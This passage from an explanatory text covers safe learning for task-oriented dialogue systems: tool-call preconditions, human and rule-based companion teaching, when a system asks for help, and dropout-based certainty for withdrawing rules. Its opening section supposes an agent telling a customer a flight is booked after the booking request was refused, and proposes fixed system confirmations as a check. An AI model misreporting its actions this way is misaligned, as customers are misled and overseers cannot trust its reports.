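An agent built on a large language model has no fixed list of replies to mask, since it can write any sentence. But it can change a company's records only through tool calls, which are requests for another program to do something, such as rebook a flight. The airline agents that Modecrua and colleagues trained worked this way. A designer can apply preconditions to tool calls, much as Williams and colleagues did for placing a phone call. For example, the program that rebooks flights could refuse any request until the customer has passed an identity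 check and pressed a key to accept the new flight and price.

Such a rule would hold no matter how badly a training update had affected the model. During reinforcement learning, an attempt to rebook too early would waste a turn but leave the booking unchanged. But the rule would not cover what the agent tells the customer. An agent whose request has been refused could still say that the new flight is booked, and the customer would discover at the airport that it wasn't. To prevent this, the designer could have the booking program send its own confirmation, in fixed wording, whenever a change goes through, and have customers told at the start of the call to rely only on that confirmation.

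## Let a human teacher step in during dialogues

Fixed rules can block only the mistakes a designer foresaw. A person following the call can also catch others, such as an offer that makes no sense given what the caller said two turns earlier. In April 2017, Chen and colleagues proposed companion teaching, in which a human teacher helps the system at individual turns while it serves callers and learns from them.

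### What the teacher sees and does

At each turn, the teacher sees the belief state and the policy's proposed action, and can accept the action, score it or replace it with another of the 16 summary actions. In the earlier example, where the caller may have asked for Chinese or Japanese food, the policy might propose making an offer immediately. The teacher would see how uncertain the food type is and could select "confirm food" instead.

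Chen and colleagues argue that call centres already work much like this. Staff consult database results that the system retrieves based on how it interprets the request, so they can see part of the belief state. When they answer customers, they often pick from suggested replies instead of typing. *A Survey on Dialog Management* (2020) describes a similar scheme in which the system recommends four replies to a customer-service expert in each round. This is harder to do by telephone, because the teacher has to read the screen and choose a reply while the caller waits.

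### Critic advice and example actions

With critic advice, the teacher leaves the system's action in place and adds a reward or penalty for it. The policy gets this signal immediately instead of at the end of the dialogue, which makes it easier to learn which turn caused a failure. But the criticism comes after the system has chosen a bad action, so it cannot correct that turn. Chen and colleagues therefore doubt that critic advice can keep a system safe early in training, when it chooses many bad actions.

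With an example action, the teacher chooses the reply, and the caller never hears what the policy proposed. The system treats the teacher's action as its own exploration. It stores the belief state, the action and the reward that followed, and updates its Q-values from them. If the action leads to failure, its Q-value falls, whereas a system that only imitated the teacher would copy the action regardless. The drawback is that picking the best of 16 actions takes the teacher longer than approving or rejecting one.

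Example actions, like recorded dialogues, can leave overestimated values uncorrected. If the policy overestimates the value of immediate offers and the teacher replaces every such offer with a question, the system may start making those offers again once the teacher leaves.

### Rewards in the teacher's absence

Chen and colleagues combined the two kinds of teaching in a method called "example action with predicted critique" (EAPC). While the teacher is present, the system carries out the teacher's actions and adds 1 point to the reward for each. It also trains a predictor on these actions and the belief states in which the teacher chose them. Given a belief state, the predictor outputs a probability for each action the teacher might take.

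When the teacher is away, the policy chooses its own action and the system compares it with the predictor's most likely one. If the predictor gives that action a probability *p*, the reward for the turn is

−1 + *p* if the policy's action matches the prediction

−1 − *p* if it does not

where −1 is the usual penalty for a turn. Suppose the predictor gives "confirm food" a probability of 0.8. The policy then gets −0.2 for confirming and −1.8 for making an offer. The caller still hears whatever the policy chose, so the predictor protects callers only by changing what the policy learns.

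The paper's pseudocode stores the system's own action for training the predictor, but according to the text, the predictor learns from the teacher's example actions. The text must be right, because a predictor trained on the system's own actions would reward the policy for repeating the actions it already chooses.

These extra rewards can also keep a policy from improving. In the experiments, success earned a reward of 30 points, so the 1.6-point gap between −0.2 and −1.8 is equivalent to about 5 percentage points of success. The policy would therefore learn to confirm even if making an offer succeeded 3 percentage points more often. Agreeing with a very confident predictor also cancels nearly all of a turn's penalty, which weakens the incentive to keep dialogues short.

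### The first experiment

Chen and colleagues ran the first test entirely in simulation, with three trials of each method. An agenda-based simulator played the callers, and a pre-trained policy with a 78% success rate played the teacher. The learning system was a deep Q-network. The teacher could teach for up to 1,500 turns and used them all at the start of training.

During training, the success rate over the previous 1,000 dialogues stayed above 70% with EAPC and was about as high with example actions alone. EAPC's success rate also varied least between trials. In tests without the teacher after 500 dialogues, EAPC achieved the success rate of nearly 70% mentioned earlier, about 10% higher than with example actions alone.

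The training curve makes both methods look better than they are because it includes dialogues in which the teacher chose the replies. If a dialogue takes six turns, the teacher's budget covers the first 250 dialogues. Suppose 78% of those succeed, and then 68% of the next 750. The average over all 1,000 is 70.5%, although the success rate is only 68% for three-quarters of callers. The test after 500 dialogues is better evidence of what the policy had learned, and EAPC's lead on that test suggests that the predicted rewards helped. The exact size of the lead is uncertain because there were only three trials.

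### When to ask for help

Using the whole teaching budget at the start wastes some of it on turns that the policy would have handled well. Chang and colleagues therefore compared rules for deciding when to teach. They had the system decide when to ask for help, because a teacher making that decision would have to watch every call.

The two simplest rules were to ask at every turn until the budget ran out, and to ask at random with a probability of 0.6. Two others used the gap between the highest and lowest Q-values in the current belief state:

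I(*b*) = max Q(*b*, *a*) − min Q(*b*, *a*)

One rule treats the state as important if I(*b*) is above 5, because a wide gap means that a bad choice would be much worse than a good one. The other rule treats the state as uncertain if I(*b*) is below 10, because a narrow gap can mean that the system has not learned which action is better. A gap of 7 triggers both rules.

An untrained network tends to give all actions similar values, so the gap between the highest and lowest values is narrow when the policy most needs help. At that stage, the system asks the teacher often under the uncertainty rule but rarely under the importance rule. This fits Chang and colleagues' finding that the importance rule used its budget slowly at first. The uncertainty rule also has a weakness, because it ignores the gap between the two best actions. If confirming is worth 12.4, offering 12.3 and asking for the restaurant's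 name −6, the system has little basis for choosing between the first two. But it does not ask the teacher, because the highest and lowest values are 18.4 apart.

The fifth rule predicts failure. It relies on the network that estimates the penalties for the remaining turns separately from the reward for success. Call the estimated reward for success T(*b*). The system asks for help when

T(*b*) < 1.2 × (average of T over the previous 25 turns)

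Chang and colleagues compare T with a recent average instead of a fixed number because the estimates are noisy early on and their scale can drift during training.

The table uses invented numbers to apply the rule to a policy that keeps asking the caller to repeat. The recent average is about 15 and barely changes during one dialogue, so the system asks the teacher when T falls below about 18.

| Turn | Expected penalties | T | Total Q-value | Ask for help? |
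|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −8 | 21 | 13 | No |
| 2 | −6 | 19 | 13 | No |
| 3 | −5 | 16 | 11 | Yes |

In Chang and colleagues' example of a failed dialogue, the rule also predicts failure on the third turn, early enough for a teacher to stop the loop.

Success is worth 30 points, so a T of 18 means a 60% chance of success, while the recent average of 15 means 50%. The system therefore asks the teacher even on turns that look somewhat better than usual. If the average rose above 25 (an 83% chance of success), T would exceed 30 and the system would ask on every turn. Yet Chang and colleagues report that the schemes with this rule did not use up their budgets when the teacher gave example actions, which seems inconsistent with the formula. A designer should choose the multiplier by experiment instead of copying the 1.2.

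### Eighteen ways to spend 1,000 turns

Chang and colleagues combined the three forms of teaching with six rules. Under the sixth, the system asks for help only when a state is uncertain and it also predicts failure. The teacher was again simulated, with a success rate of about 78%, and this time was limited to 1,000 turns. The results are averages over eight runs. In the table, the Risk Index (RI) is the number of failed dialogues beyond those expected at a 65% success rate, and the Hitting Time (HT) is the number of dialogues the policy needs to reach 70% success in tests without the teacher.

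| When the system asks | Critic advice: RI | Example action: RI | EAPC: RI | Critic advice: HT | Example action: HT | EAPC: HT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At once | 98.5 | 110.6 | 56.1 | 3,391 | 3,479 | 4,355 |
| At random | 193.4 | 102.4 | 65.5 | 3,669 | 3,519 | 2,979 |
| Important state | 230.8 | 121.7 | 66.0 | 3,576 | 4,340 | 3,769 |
| Uncertain state | 183.5 | 95.8 | 44.5 | 3,230 | 2,955 | 3,300 |
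| Predicted failure | 154.4 | 86.2 | 53.6 | 3,089 | 2,921 | 2,798 |
| Uncertain and predicted failure | 131.6 | 101.8 | 54.6 | 2,891 | 3,393 | 2,702 |
| No teaching | 202.9 | 202.9 | 202.9 | 3,204 | 3,204 | 3,204 |

How the teacher taught mattered more for safety than when. Even the least safe EAPC scheme had a lower Risk Index (66.0) than the safest scheme that used example actions alone (86.2). EAPC in uncertain states was the safest scheme and cut the Risk Index by 78%.

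The differences between rules within EAPC are less certain. If the success rate spends 1,000 dialogues near or below the acceptable level, chance in the outcomes alone gives each index a standard error of about

√(1,000 × 0.65 × 0.35 / 8) ≈ 5

and differences between training runs add more. The gap between 44.5 and 53.6 could easily be noise.

With critic advice in important states, the Risk Index was 230.8, higher than with no teaching. Chang and colleagues suggest that even correct guidance can confuse a system if it comes at the wrong time. This scheme is also weak early in training, because the system rarely asks for advice and the teacher's criticism can't stop a bad action. When the teacher criticised from the first turn instead, the index fell to 98.5.

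Eleven of the 18 schemes had longer Hitting Times than no teaching, including the safest one, though only by about 100 dialogues. All three schemes that relied on predicted failure alone learned faster than the untaught policy. The fastest of the 18 was EAPC with the combined rule, which reached the target about 500 dialogues sooner than the untaught policy. Its Risk Index was about 10 higher than the safest scheme's, but a company might reasonably prefer it for its faster learning.

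The safest scheme avoided about 158 failed dialogues with at most 1,000 taught turns, or about one failure avoided for every six turns. If the teacher had instead handled 167 whole dialogues of six turns each, with a 78% success rate against 45% for the untrained policy, that would have avoided only about 55 failures. Most of the benefit must therefore have come from what the policy learned and from asking for help at well-chosen moments.

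### When few callers say whether they succeeded

Chang and colleagues also tested EAPC when only 30% of the simulated callers gave feedback. Without teaching, the Risk Index rose to 608.2. The combined rule did best, at 155.4, followed by asking when failure was predicted, at 171.5, and asking in uncertain states, at 183.3. Asking in important states gave 308.8.

Teaching therefore prevented most of the additional failures, but learning remained slow. The fastest scheme, asking in uncertain states, took 5,877 dialogues to reach the target. The combined rule, the safest scheme, took 8,421, and asking at random did not reach the target within 10,000. A line that receives 50 calls a night would need about four months to take 5,877 calls.

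Sparse feedback does so much damage partly because, under the paper's formula, the system gets the 30 points only if the caller reports a success. A satisfied caller who gives no feedback therefore counts the same as a failure. At a feedback rate of 30%, a success is worth 9 points on average, so one that takes more than ten turns has a lower expected return than a failure after one turn. EAPC's predicted rewards arrive at every turn whether or not the caller reports anything, which probably explains much of their value here.

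### What the simulations leave out

The simulated teacher answered instantly and cost nothing. Telephone callers would have to wait in silence while a human teacher read the belief state and chose a reply. If 5% of callers hung up during such a pause, 1,000 pauses would lose 50 calls, nearly a third of the 158 failures that the best scheme avoided.

Choosing 1,000 actions at ten seconds each takes less than three hours, but the requests don't arrive together. If the system spread them over 700 calls, at 50 calls a night, someone would have to stand by every night for two weeks. A call centre with staff already on duty could handle this work more easily than a small company whose line runs unattended at night.

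The simulated teacher failed 22% of its own dialogues, but as a trained policy it was probably more consistent than a group of people would be. Real teachers may disagree with each other. If 60% of them would confirm in some state and 40% would make an offer, the predictor learns a probability of 0.6 for confirming, and the policy loses 0.6 points whenever it makes an offer in that state, even though 40% of its teachers would do the same. People can also listen to the caller's voice, which helps them choose well but makes their choices harder to predict from the belief state. But experienced staff might succeed far more often than 78% of the time, so the simulations could understate what a good teacher can do.

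A fixed budget also hides how much help a system would use if there were no limit. In *Incremental Learning from Scratch for Task-Oriented Dialogue Systems*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) let a customer-service system call in staff whenever it was uncertain. The system scores its possible replies 50 times, each time with a random variation in its internal summary of the dialogue, and calls in staff if the results differ too much. It also does so if every reply's average probability is below 0.3. This second test is for the early period, when the network has learned nothing and the 50 results agree only because it rates all replies about equally every time.

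Wang and colleagues trained a system from scratch on five sets of artificial dialogues, with the correct answers in the dataset standing in for human staff. The system learned by imitating these answers, not by reinforcement. On the simplest set, it handed over 24.1% of turns during training and 0.3% in later tests. On the hardest, it handed over 61.6% and 24.1%. In the tests, it chose the right reply on at least 99.8% of the turns it handled itself. But the hardest set has 20,000 training dialogues with about six system turns each, so real staff would have had to supply about 76,000 replies.

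Requests that are new to a system can further increase the human teacher's workload. When Wang and colleagues trained the system on the simplest set and then gave it the hardest one, it asked a human for help on 42.0% of turns if they stopped it learning and on 79.4% if it kept learning. They suspected that it was forgetting old replies as it learned new ones. Its accuracy on the turns it handled itself rose from 78.6% to 98.1%, so customers would have had excellent service, but people would have had to handle most of the turns.

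### Learning from users' corrections

Callers can do some of the teaching by correcting the system, because they know what they meant. In *Dialogue Learning with Human Teaching and Feedback*, Liu, Tür and colleagues (2018) used such corrections to train a film-booking system. They first trained it on recorded dialogues. It then held new dialogues under its own policy, and after each turn an expert user corrected any mistake in its record of the user's goal, such as the wrong date or cinema. They added the corrected dialogues to the recordings and retrained the system. Finally, they used reinforcement learning with a reward at the end of each dialogue, which requires much less of the user.

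The corrected dialogues cover situations that the recordings miss. The system's own policy produces these dialogues, so they contain the situations in which it goes wrong. The system identified every detail of the user's goal 84.57% of the time on recorded dialogues, but only 50.51% in live ones with unfamiliar phrasing. After 500 corrected dialogues, the live figure rose to 67.47%.

Liu and colleagues also asked crowd workers to read transcripts and rate each reply from 1 to 5. The average rating rose from 3.99 after training on recordings to 4.38 after 1,000 corrected dialogues, and to 4.60 after reinforcement learning. But the users in training were simulated, and a simulator has an explicit goal and can keep correcting a system indefinitely. The system updated only after every 25 dialogues, so the corrections helped later users more than the ones who made them.

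*Dialogue Learning with Human-in-the-Loop* (2017) shows that real people can teach a system after it has answered. In its experiments, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk gave feedback on a program's answers to questions. Like critic advice, this feedback comes too late to improve the answer it addresses.

More recent methods use complaints that people make anyway. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) compares the probability of each word in a language model's reply before and after the model has read the user's next message:

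signal = log(probability with the complaint / probability without it)

Suppose the model gives an address when the caller wanted only a phone number, and the caller complains. If the model's probability for a word of the address falls from 0.6 to 0.1 when the complaint is added to its input, the signal is log(0.1/0.6) ≈ −1.8, and training makes that word less likely. This requires no teacher or rating, but callers who hang up instead of complaining give no correction. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) presents a method that also learns from real users' messages, but tests it on a fixed collection of conversations and leaves learning during service for later work.

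### A trial with real support staff

Airbnb has tried something close to companion teaching with its own staff. *Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot in which 40 support workers handled more than 5,000 cases in a written messaging service. For each case, a language model proposed two replies. The worker marked which was better, decided whether to use it and explained why, rated the documents the model had drawn on, and added any that were missing. A bad proposal therefore took some of the worker's time but did not have to reach the customer.

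The company periodically retrained its models on these annotations, and cut the time for an update from three months to weeks. The score for correct replies rose from 0.851 to 0.882, and the score for helpfulness from 0.658 to 0.713. Training on annotations made outside live service had already raised the scores to 0.868 and 0.691, so the gain from teaching during service was fairly small. The scores measure the quality of replies, not how often customers got their problems solved.

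The pilot gives some evidence on delay and error, which the simulations leave out. Workers annotated about 11 cases a day alongside their normal work and were about as productive as colleagues who did no annotation. In a further test with about 2,000 cases, Zhao and colleagues found that most annotations were just as reliable when workers made them after the conversation. Only reports of missing documents were clearly better when made at once (76.5% agreement, compared with 63.9%). A language model screened the annotated examples before they were used to train the model that writes replies, and it removed 34.5% of them. This suggests that real teaching data need more checking than the output of a simulated teacher.

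This pilot provides little evidence about phone calls because its customers could wait hours for an answer. A phone system could collect critic advice after the call, but a teacher has to supply an example action before the system speaks.

### Language models as teachers

A language model could take the teacher's place and be available at any hour. It can already use the same inputs and outputs as a human companion teacher. For example, a prompt in *An Efficient Task-Oriented Dialogue Policy* (2025) gives a language model the dialogue state and instructs it to return an action in the system's format.

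*DialogXpert* (2025) splits the teacher's work between two language models. One suggests actions, a small Q-network picks the suggestion with the highest value, and the other model scores the result of each turn. The suggestions can keep senseless actions from reaching the user, while the scores work like critic advice. But if both models are wrong about callers in the same way, the second will reward the first's mistakes.

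Other developers have the teacher finish teaching before reinforcement learning starts. In *TSBPO* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol carries out tasks in a training environment, and a much smaller model learns from Sol's successful attempts. *PEARL* (2026) does this for a tutoring system, with 193,000 training samples from conversations between DeepSeek-V3.2 and a simulated student. These methods give the small model a good start, but no teacher steps in if it gets worse later.

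*Sibyl* (2026) trains a small model to recognise when it should consult a larger one. During training, the larger model proposes an action at each step of the tasks that the small model failed. Where the proposed action differs from the original, it replaces the original and the small model continues from there. This tests directly whether one piece of advice could have made the attempt succeed, whereas a gap between Q-values is only indirect evidence. The tasks were not phone calls, and the method has to return to the same point and try again, which is possible with a simulator but not with a real caller.

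A company would also need a reason to train a smaller policy when a language model good enough to teach it could take the calls itself. The main reasons are speed and cost, which also limit how often the policy can consult the language model. *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes direct use of a language model during retraining as prohibitively expensive for complex tasks. Consulting the model on a total of 1,000 turns would cost little, but a system that consulted it on most turns would lose the savings that justified training the smaller policy.

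## Use hand-written rules as the teacher and decide when to withdraw them

Many companies that might let a system learn from live calls already handle those calls with hand-written rules, which can serve as the teacher. In September 2017, Chen and colleagues replaced the human companion teacher with such rules. A program can work out what the rules would do on every turn of every call without making the caller wait, so there is no need to limit how often the system consults them.

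Rules usually teach less well than a person. Chen and colleagues' rules succeeded in 69.5% of simulated dialogues, compared with about 78% for the simulated human teacher in the earlier experiments. The networks that learned from the rules eventually reached about 75%. A company that left the rules in charge permanently would fail 5.6 more callers in every hundred than it needed to, or about 1,000 a year on a line with 50 calls a night. But if it drops the rules before the network is ready, the success rate falls sharply, so most of the method is about when to withdraw them.

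### The three rules

The rules run in a fixed order, and the first one whose condition holds decides the action:

1. Go through area, food, price range and name, and confirm the first slot whose most likely value has a probability of at least 0.1 and below 0.6.
2. Offer a restaurant if at least one slot has a value that is more probable than the caller not having mentioned the slot.
3. Ask for the area, food or price range, picked at random.

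For the caller in the first section, the first rule confirms Chinese food, and once the caller says "yes", the second rule offers a Chinese restaurant in the centre. The pseudocode for the second rule in Chen, Zhou and colleagues' supplementary materials contains a mistake. Its loop stops at the first slot with a usable value, which would limit every offer to one constraint. In the accompanying text, the rule collects all the slots with usable values.

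### Thirty-two votes on one turn

The learning system is a deep Q-network with two hidden layers of 128 units, each followed by dropout. Dropout sets each unit's output to zero with probability 0.2 and multiplies the remaining outputs by 1/(1 − 0.2) = 1.25 to compensate. Designers normally use it only in training, to keep a network from fitting its examples too closely, but Chen and colleagues also leave it on during calls. The system passes the same belief state through the network 32 times, with different units switched off each time, and counts the top-rated action of each pass as a vote. The network proposes the action with the most votes, and that action's share of the votes is the network's certainty.

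Suppose the system has not yet confirmed the food, and 20 of the network's 32 passes favour offering a restaurant, 8 favour confirming the food and 4 favour asking for the price range. The network proposes an offer with a certainty of 20/32 = 0.625, whereas the rules would confirm the food.

Chen and colleagues could have measured how much the Q-values vary between passes, but that variance has no fixed scale, which makes it hard to choose a threshold. A share of votes always lies between 0 and 1. It is still a rough measurement. If 62.5% of passes would favour the offer in the long run, a sample of 32 has a standard error of

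√(0.625 × 0.375 / 32) ≈ 0.086

or about 9 percentage points.

### From the votes to the decision

Chen and colleagues average the certainty over all the turns of a dialogue, and then over a window of recent dialogues, because it varies a lot from one dialogue to the next. If the example dialogue has four turns with certainties of 0.625, 0.75, 0.875 and 0.75, it contributes 0.75 to this moving average. The vote on the current turn therefore affects only later callers, and low certainty on that turn does not make the rules take over immediately.

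At the start of each dialogue, the system compares the moving average *C* with a threshold *C*ₜₕ, at which the rules should no longer be needed:

λ = (*C*ₜₕ − *C*) / (*C*ₜₕ − *C*ₘᵢₙ)

*C*ₘᵢₙ is the lowest value that the moving average reached in the experiments. λ is therefore 1 when the network is least certain and 0 at the threshold. The probability that the rules choose the action on any given turn is

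*p* = 1.618 − 1 / (λ + 0.618)

which also falls from 1 to 0.

Chen and colleagues do not give their threshold, so this example assumes *C*ₜₕ = 0.90, *C*ₘᵢₙ = 0.40 and a moving average of 0.70. Then λ is 0.20/0.50 = 0.4 and *p* is about 0.64. The system asks "Did you want Chinese food?" with probability *p* and otherwise makes an offer. The probability of asking the question would be the same if all 32 votes had gone to the offer.

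The curved formula keeps the rules in control for longer than a linear function would. In early experiments with a linear function, performance dropped badly at the start of training, probably because giving the network even a small share of turns affects most callers. At λ = 0.8, a linear function gives the network 20% of turns, so the network chooses at least one turn in 74% of six-turn dialogues. The curved formula gives it about 9% of turns, which affects 42% of dialogues.

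Teaching ends once the moving average has stayed above the threshold for a full window of dialogues. The algorithm cannot bring the rules back, so the operator has to notice and step in if a later update damages the policy or callers begin to ask for something new. The operator of a live line also has to guess *C*ₘᵢₙ in advance, probably from simulation, because the lowest certainty is known only after training.

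### Rewards and separate stores

Until teaching ends, the rules also act as a critic. The system adds 0.05 to the reward when its action matches the rules and subtracts 0.05 when it does not. Each turn normally carries a penalty of 0.05 and success earns 1, so a turn that follows the rules has a net reward of 0 and one that departs from them has a net reward of −0.10. A single departure is therefore worthwhile only if it raises the chance of success by more than 10 percentage points. This pulls an untrained network towards sensible behaviour, but it would also stop a better network from using much of what it had learned.

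The system keeps two replay stores, one for turns where the rules chose the action and one for turns where the network did. Each update uses a batch of turns drawn from the rules' store with probability *p*, and from the network's store otherwise. Suppose the rules chose on 1,920 of the first 2,400 turns, and *p* has since fallen to 0.3. With a single store, about 80% of the training examples would still come from the rules, but with two stores the share averages 30% across updates. The network therefore learns more from the consequences of its own choices as it takes over from the rules.

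### Eight methods compared

Chen and colleagues trained each method on 10,000 dialogues with an agenda-based simulator that included recognition errors, and averaged the results over 40 runs. The acceptable level was 69.5%, the success rate of the hand-written rules. Final success is the success rate over the last 2,000 dialogues.

| Method | Safety loss | Efficiency loss (millions) | Final success |
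|---|---|---|---|
| **Without a teacher** | | | |
| Plain deep Q-network | 1,043.3 | 5.347 | 68.4% |
| Dropout, 1 pass | 321.4 | 2.491 | 70.9% |
| Dropout, 32 votes | 258.0 | 0.756 | 74.9% |
| Actor-critic | 1,020.8 | 2.990 | 72.7% |
| **With the rules as teacher** | | | |
| Actor-critic, pre-trained on 500 dialogues | 176.9 | 2.054 | 72.6% |
| Example actions in the first 500 dialogues | 48.8 | 0.580 | 75.1% |
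| Gradual withdrawal, one store | 30.6 | 0.626 | 74.9% |
| Gradual withdrawal, two stores (full method) | 18.6 | 0.535 | 75.1% |

Without any teacher, single-pass dropout cut the plain network's safety loss by more than two-thirds, and voting cut what remained by a fifth. With the full method, only 18.6 more dialogues out of 10,000 failed than would have at the acceptable level. The teacher improved the service callers got during learning but made almost no difference to final success, which was 74.9% with voting alone and 75.1% with the full method.

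Most of that value came from the simplest kind of teaching, letting the rules handle the first 500 dialogues, which reduced the loss from 258.0 to 48.8. The full method added rewards for agreement, gradual withdrawal and a second store, which together removed another 30.2. Chen and colleagues tested only the store separately. They did not try withdrawing the rules on a fixed timetable, for instance in equal steps over the first 1,000 dialogues. The results therefore support gradual withdrawal in combination with the other additions, but they don't show that timing it by certainty works better than following a fixed timetable.

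The comparison with pre-training is less one-sided than it looks, because the pre-trained policy used a different algorithm, an actor-critic. Pre-training removed 83% of the actor-critic's starting loss of 1,020.8, and the early example actions removed 81% of the 32-vote network's loss. Some of the loss that remained after pre-training came from a dip in performance when reinforcement learning began, possibly because the critic was untrained. A pre-trained 32-vote network would have been a fairer comparison, but it was not among the eight tested.

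### A standard set by the teacher

Because the acceptable level is set this way, a system that lets the rules choose every action has almost no safety loss, and the full method starts out close to such a system. If a company required 75% instead, 1,000 dialogues handled entirely by the rules would add 0.055 × 1,000 = 55 to the loss, more than the full method's total over 10,000 dialogues.

The method therefore suits a company whose rules already give acceptable service, and offers much less to one with poor rules or none.

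Noise also makes small differences in the loss hard to interpret when performance is near the acceptable level. In a single run with a window of 1,000 dialogues, it adds about 6 to the loss for every 1,000 dialogues at that level. Averaging the 40 curves before adding up the shortfalls would remove most of this false loss, but Chen and colleagues do not say whether they did so. The gap between 258.0 and 18.6 is far too large for this to matter, but the gap between 30.6 and 18.6 calls for more caution.

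All the callers and recognition errors were simulated, and the rules and the network used the same simulator throughout. The experiment therefore could not show how well either would work with people, or whether the network's certainty would rise at the right pace on real calls.

### Can the votes agree and be wrong?

All 32 votes come from one network, with a fifth of its units switched off for each vote. If the network has learned something false from the training dialogues, most of the votes will probably contain the same mistake. Rewarding it for agreeing with the rules may make this more likely, because the rewards widen the gap between the action the rules select and all the others. Certainty could then rise because the network has learned to copy the rules, before it has learned what to do without them.

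Tests outside dialogue give another reason to be careful with dropout's uncertainty estimates. Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025), in *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, trained networks to reproduce a simple curve without any examples from its middle section. A Gaussian process and a fully Bayesian network both became less certain in the gap, but the dropout network's uncertainty stayed about the same everywhere. In a second test, on a two-dimensional surface, the dropout network made large errors in the region missing from its training data, with no increase in uncertainty. On a restaurant line, an unusual request is the equivalent of the gap. The system most needs help with such requests, but the votes may give no warning.

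These were toy problems, and Djupskås and colleagues call for further experiments before anyone rejects the method. They also measured the spread of a predicted number rather than a share of votes. Chen and colleagues' system depends less on accuracy in individual states because it uses certainty only as an average over many dialogues, though it needs that average to rise as the policy improves. The 2025 result is therefore a stronger objection to switching turn by turn than to withdrawing the rules gradually.

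Choosing the threshold is a separate difficulty. *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics*, a 2023 tutorial, finds that dropout networks trained on the same data produce very different uncertainty maps depending on the dropout rate, the length of training and the size of the network. A company that enlarges its network would therefore have to choose a new threshold. *Towards Reliable Uncertainty Quantification via Deep Ensembles in Multi-output Regression Task* (Yang and Yee, 2023) repeats Osband's (2016) objection that dropout estimates risk, not uncertainty. Risk is the randomness that would remain however much data the system had, while uncertainty comes from having too little data. If the votes reflect risk, they may stay divided in some states however many calls the system takes, and the rules could remain in use long after the network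 performs better than they do.

Tegho, Budzianowski and Gašić (2017) tested dropout on the restaurant task in *Uncertainty Estimates for Efficient Neural Network-based Dialogue Policy Optimisation*, using a single pass per turn so that the variation between passes would drive exploration. Dropout learned no faster or more steadily than a plain deep Q-network that explored at random. A network with a distribution for every weight, like Lipton and colleagues', performed almost as well as a Gaussian process. The ranking was similar when the researchers trained the policies at a 15% semantic error rate and tested them at 45%.

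This conflicts with the table above, where a single dropout pass cut the safety loss from 1,043.3 to 321.4. The two groups used different simulators and settings, and Tegho and colleagues averaged only three runs, so neither result is conclusive. Tegho and colleagues also did not test 32 votes. Part of the benefit of voting may come from a majority of 32 passes being less erratic than one pass, rather than from measuring certainty.

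There is also some evidence for dropout. In *Guiding Reinforcement Learning Using Uncertainty-Aware Large Language Models*, Shoaeinaeini and Harrison (2024) applied it to the teacher, a language model that advised a learning system on tasks other than dialogue. They reduced the teacher's influence when its answers varied between passes. The system learned better than with unadjusted advice, and average entropy, one measure of the variation, was higher when the advice was wrong.

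A developer who wants a more dependable signal could train several networks from different random starts and combine their votes. Djupskås and colleagues found that combining such networks restored the missing uncertainty in the gap, but required much more computation. *Inspect, Understand, Overcome*, a 2021 survey of AI safety methods, reports that ensembles give more diverse estimates than dropout, whose estimates can be overconfident when they are wrong.

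### Other ways to switch between policies

*Efficient Dialogue Complementary Policy Learning* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2021) uses the votes at each turn to choose between the network and a second policy, a memory of how well each action worked in similar past situations. The system makes 50 dropout passes and follows the network only if more than 70% of the votes favour its action and that action's estimated value is higher than the remembered one. The turn in the example has a certainty of only 0.625, so the memory would choose the action.

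In simulated taxi bookings, this system succeeded 60.9% of the time after 100 rounds of training, compared with 49.7% for a version that learned from the memory but never let it choose the action. After 300 rounds, the rates were 68.2% and 64.4%. When 33 people tried the trained systems, the two versions succeeded in 64% and 62% of taxi dialogues. With only 50 dialogues each, that difference is well within chance, and people rated the second version higher. Letting the memory choose actions seems to help early in training, a stage this trial didn't test. The memory starts empty and fills with the system's own attempts, so it can't protect the first callers as working rules can.

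Amazon's Alexa division kept a trusted policy in service permanently. In the mixture of a copying model and a learning model from *Scalable and Robust Self-Learning for Skill Routing in Large-Scale Conversational AI Systems*, the share of each type of request that goes to the copying model is

(minimum agreement − learner's agreement) / (1 − learner's agreement)

If the learner agrees with the existing policy on 80% of requests and the minimum is 90%, the share of requests sent to the copying model is 0.10/0.20 = 0.5. Overall agreement is then 90% if that model copies perfectly. The engineers can retrain the copying model less often than the learner, so improvements are gradually added to the trusted behaviour.

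A trial with about 6 million customers tested four successive weekly versions. Satisfaction generally rose, but the fourth version did worse than the third. An estimate from logged requests had predicted the decline, but the engineers released the fourth version anyway because the predicted drop was within their limits. The mixture controls only how much behaviour changes, so engineers also need to check whether the change is an improvement.

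Recent work on language models has studied how to keep a learner from depending on its teacher. In *SocraticPO* (2026), the model first answers alone. If it is wrong, a teacher explains the mistake, and a correct answer after that earns a reduced reward. Chen and colleagues instead add a reward when the rules choose. This is less likely to encourage dependence than it may seem, because a random draw decides when the rules step in and the network has no action for requesting help. Ji, Wang and colleagues, in *Learning Agentic Policy from Action Guidance* (2026), use guidance only as a fallback and train on guided and unguided attempts together, so that the model can later manage without it. *Memory-Based Advantage Shaping for LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reduces the teacher's influence to almost nothing once the policy has improved beyond the advice. The three 2026 papers suggest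 ways to withdraw the rules, but a method that waits for a wrong answer before helping would let the caller hear the mistake.

A company could also decide when to withdraw the rules by the system's current success rate, which *A Survey on Dialog Management* mentions as an alternative to certainty. It could randomly assign each call to be handled entirely by the rules or entirely by the network, and withdraw the rules only when the network has done at least as well. If the network succeeds in 75% of calls and the rules in 69.5%, each needs about 500 calls before the 95% confidence interval for the difference excludes zero. That is 1,000 calls in all, or 20 nights at 50 calls a night. The network should already have done well in simulation, because 500 callers would depend on it alone, and its weights should stay fixed during the test.

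### Rules revised after studying the learned policy

After training, Chen and colleagues compared one optimised policy, which had a 76.7% success rate, with the rules to see where their choices differed. They ran 5,000 simulated dialogues with the rules and recorded what the learned policy would have done on each turn. When the rules offered a restaurant that matched a single constraint, the learned policy would have chosen a different action more than half the time, often asking about the area. The rules also confirmed areas, price ranges and names in many situations where the learned policy would have made an offer.

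The researchers turned these two disagreements into rules. The system now asks for the area before suggesting anything if it knows only one other constraint, such as Chinese food. It still follows the old confirmation rule for food, but it confirms an area, price range or name only if its probability is at least 0.1 and lower than the probability that the caller has not mentioned that slot.

| Policy | Success rate | Average turns | Average reward |
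|---|---|---|---|
| Original rules | 69.5% | 4.58 | 0.466 |
| With the area question | 74.9% | 5.16 | 0.491 |
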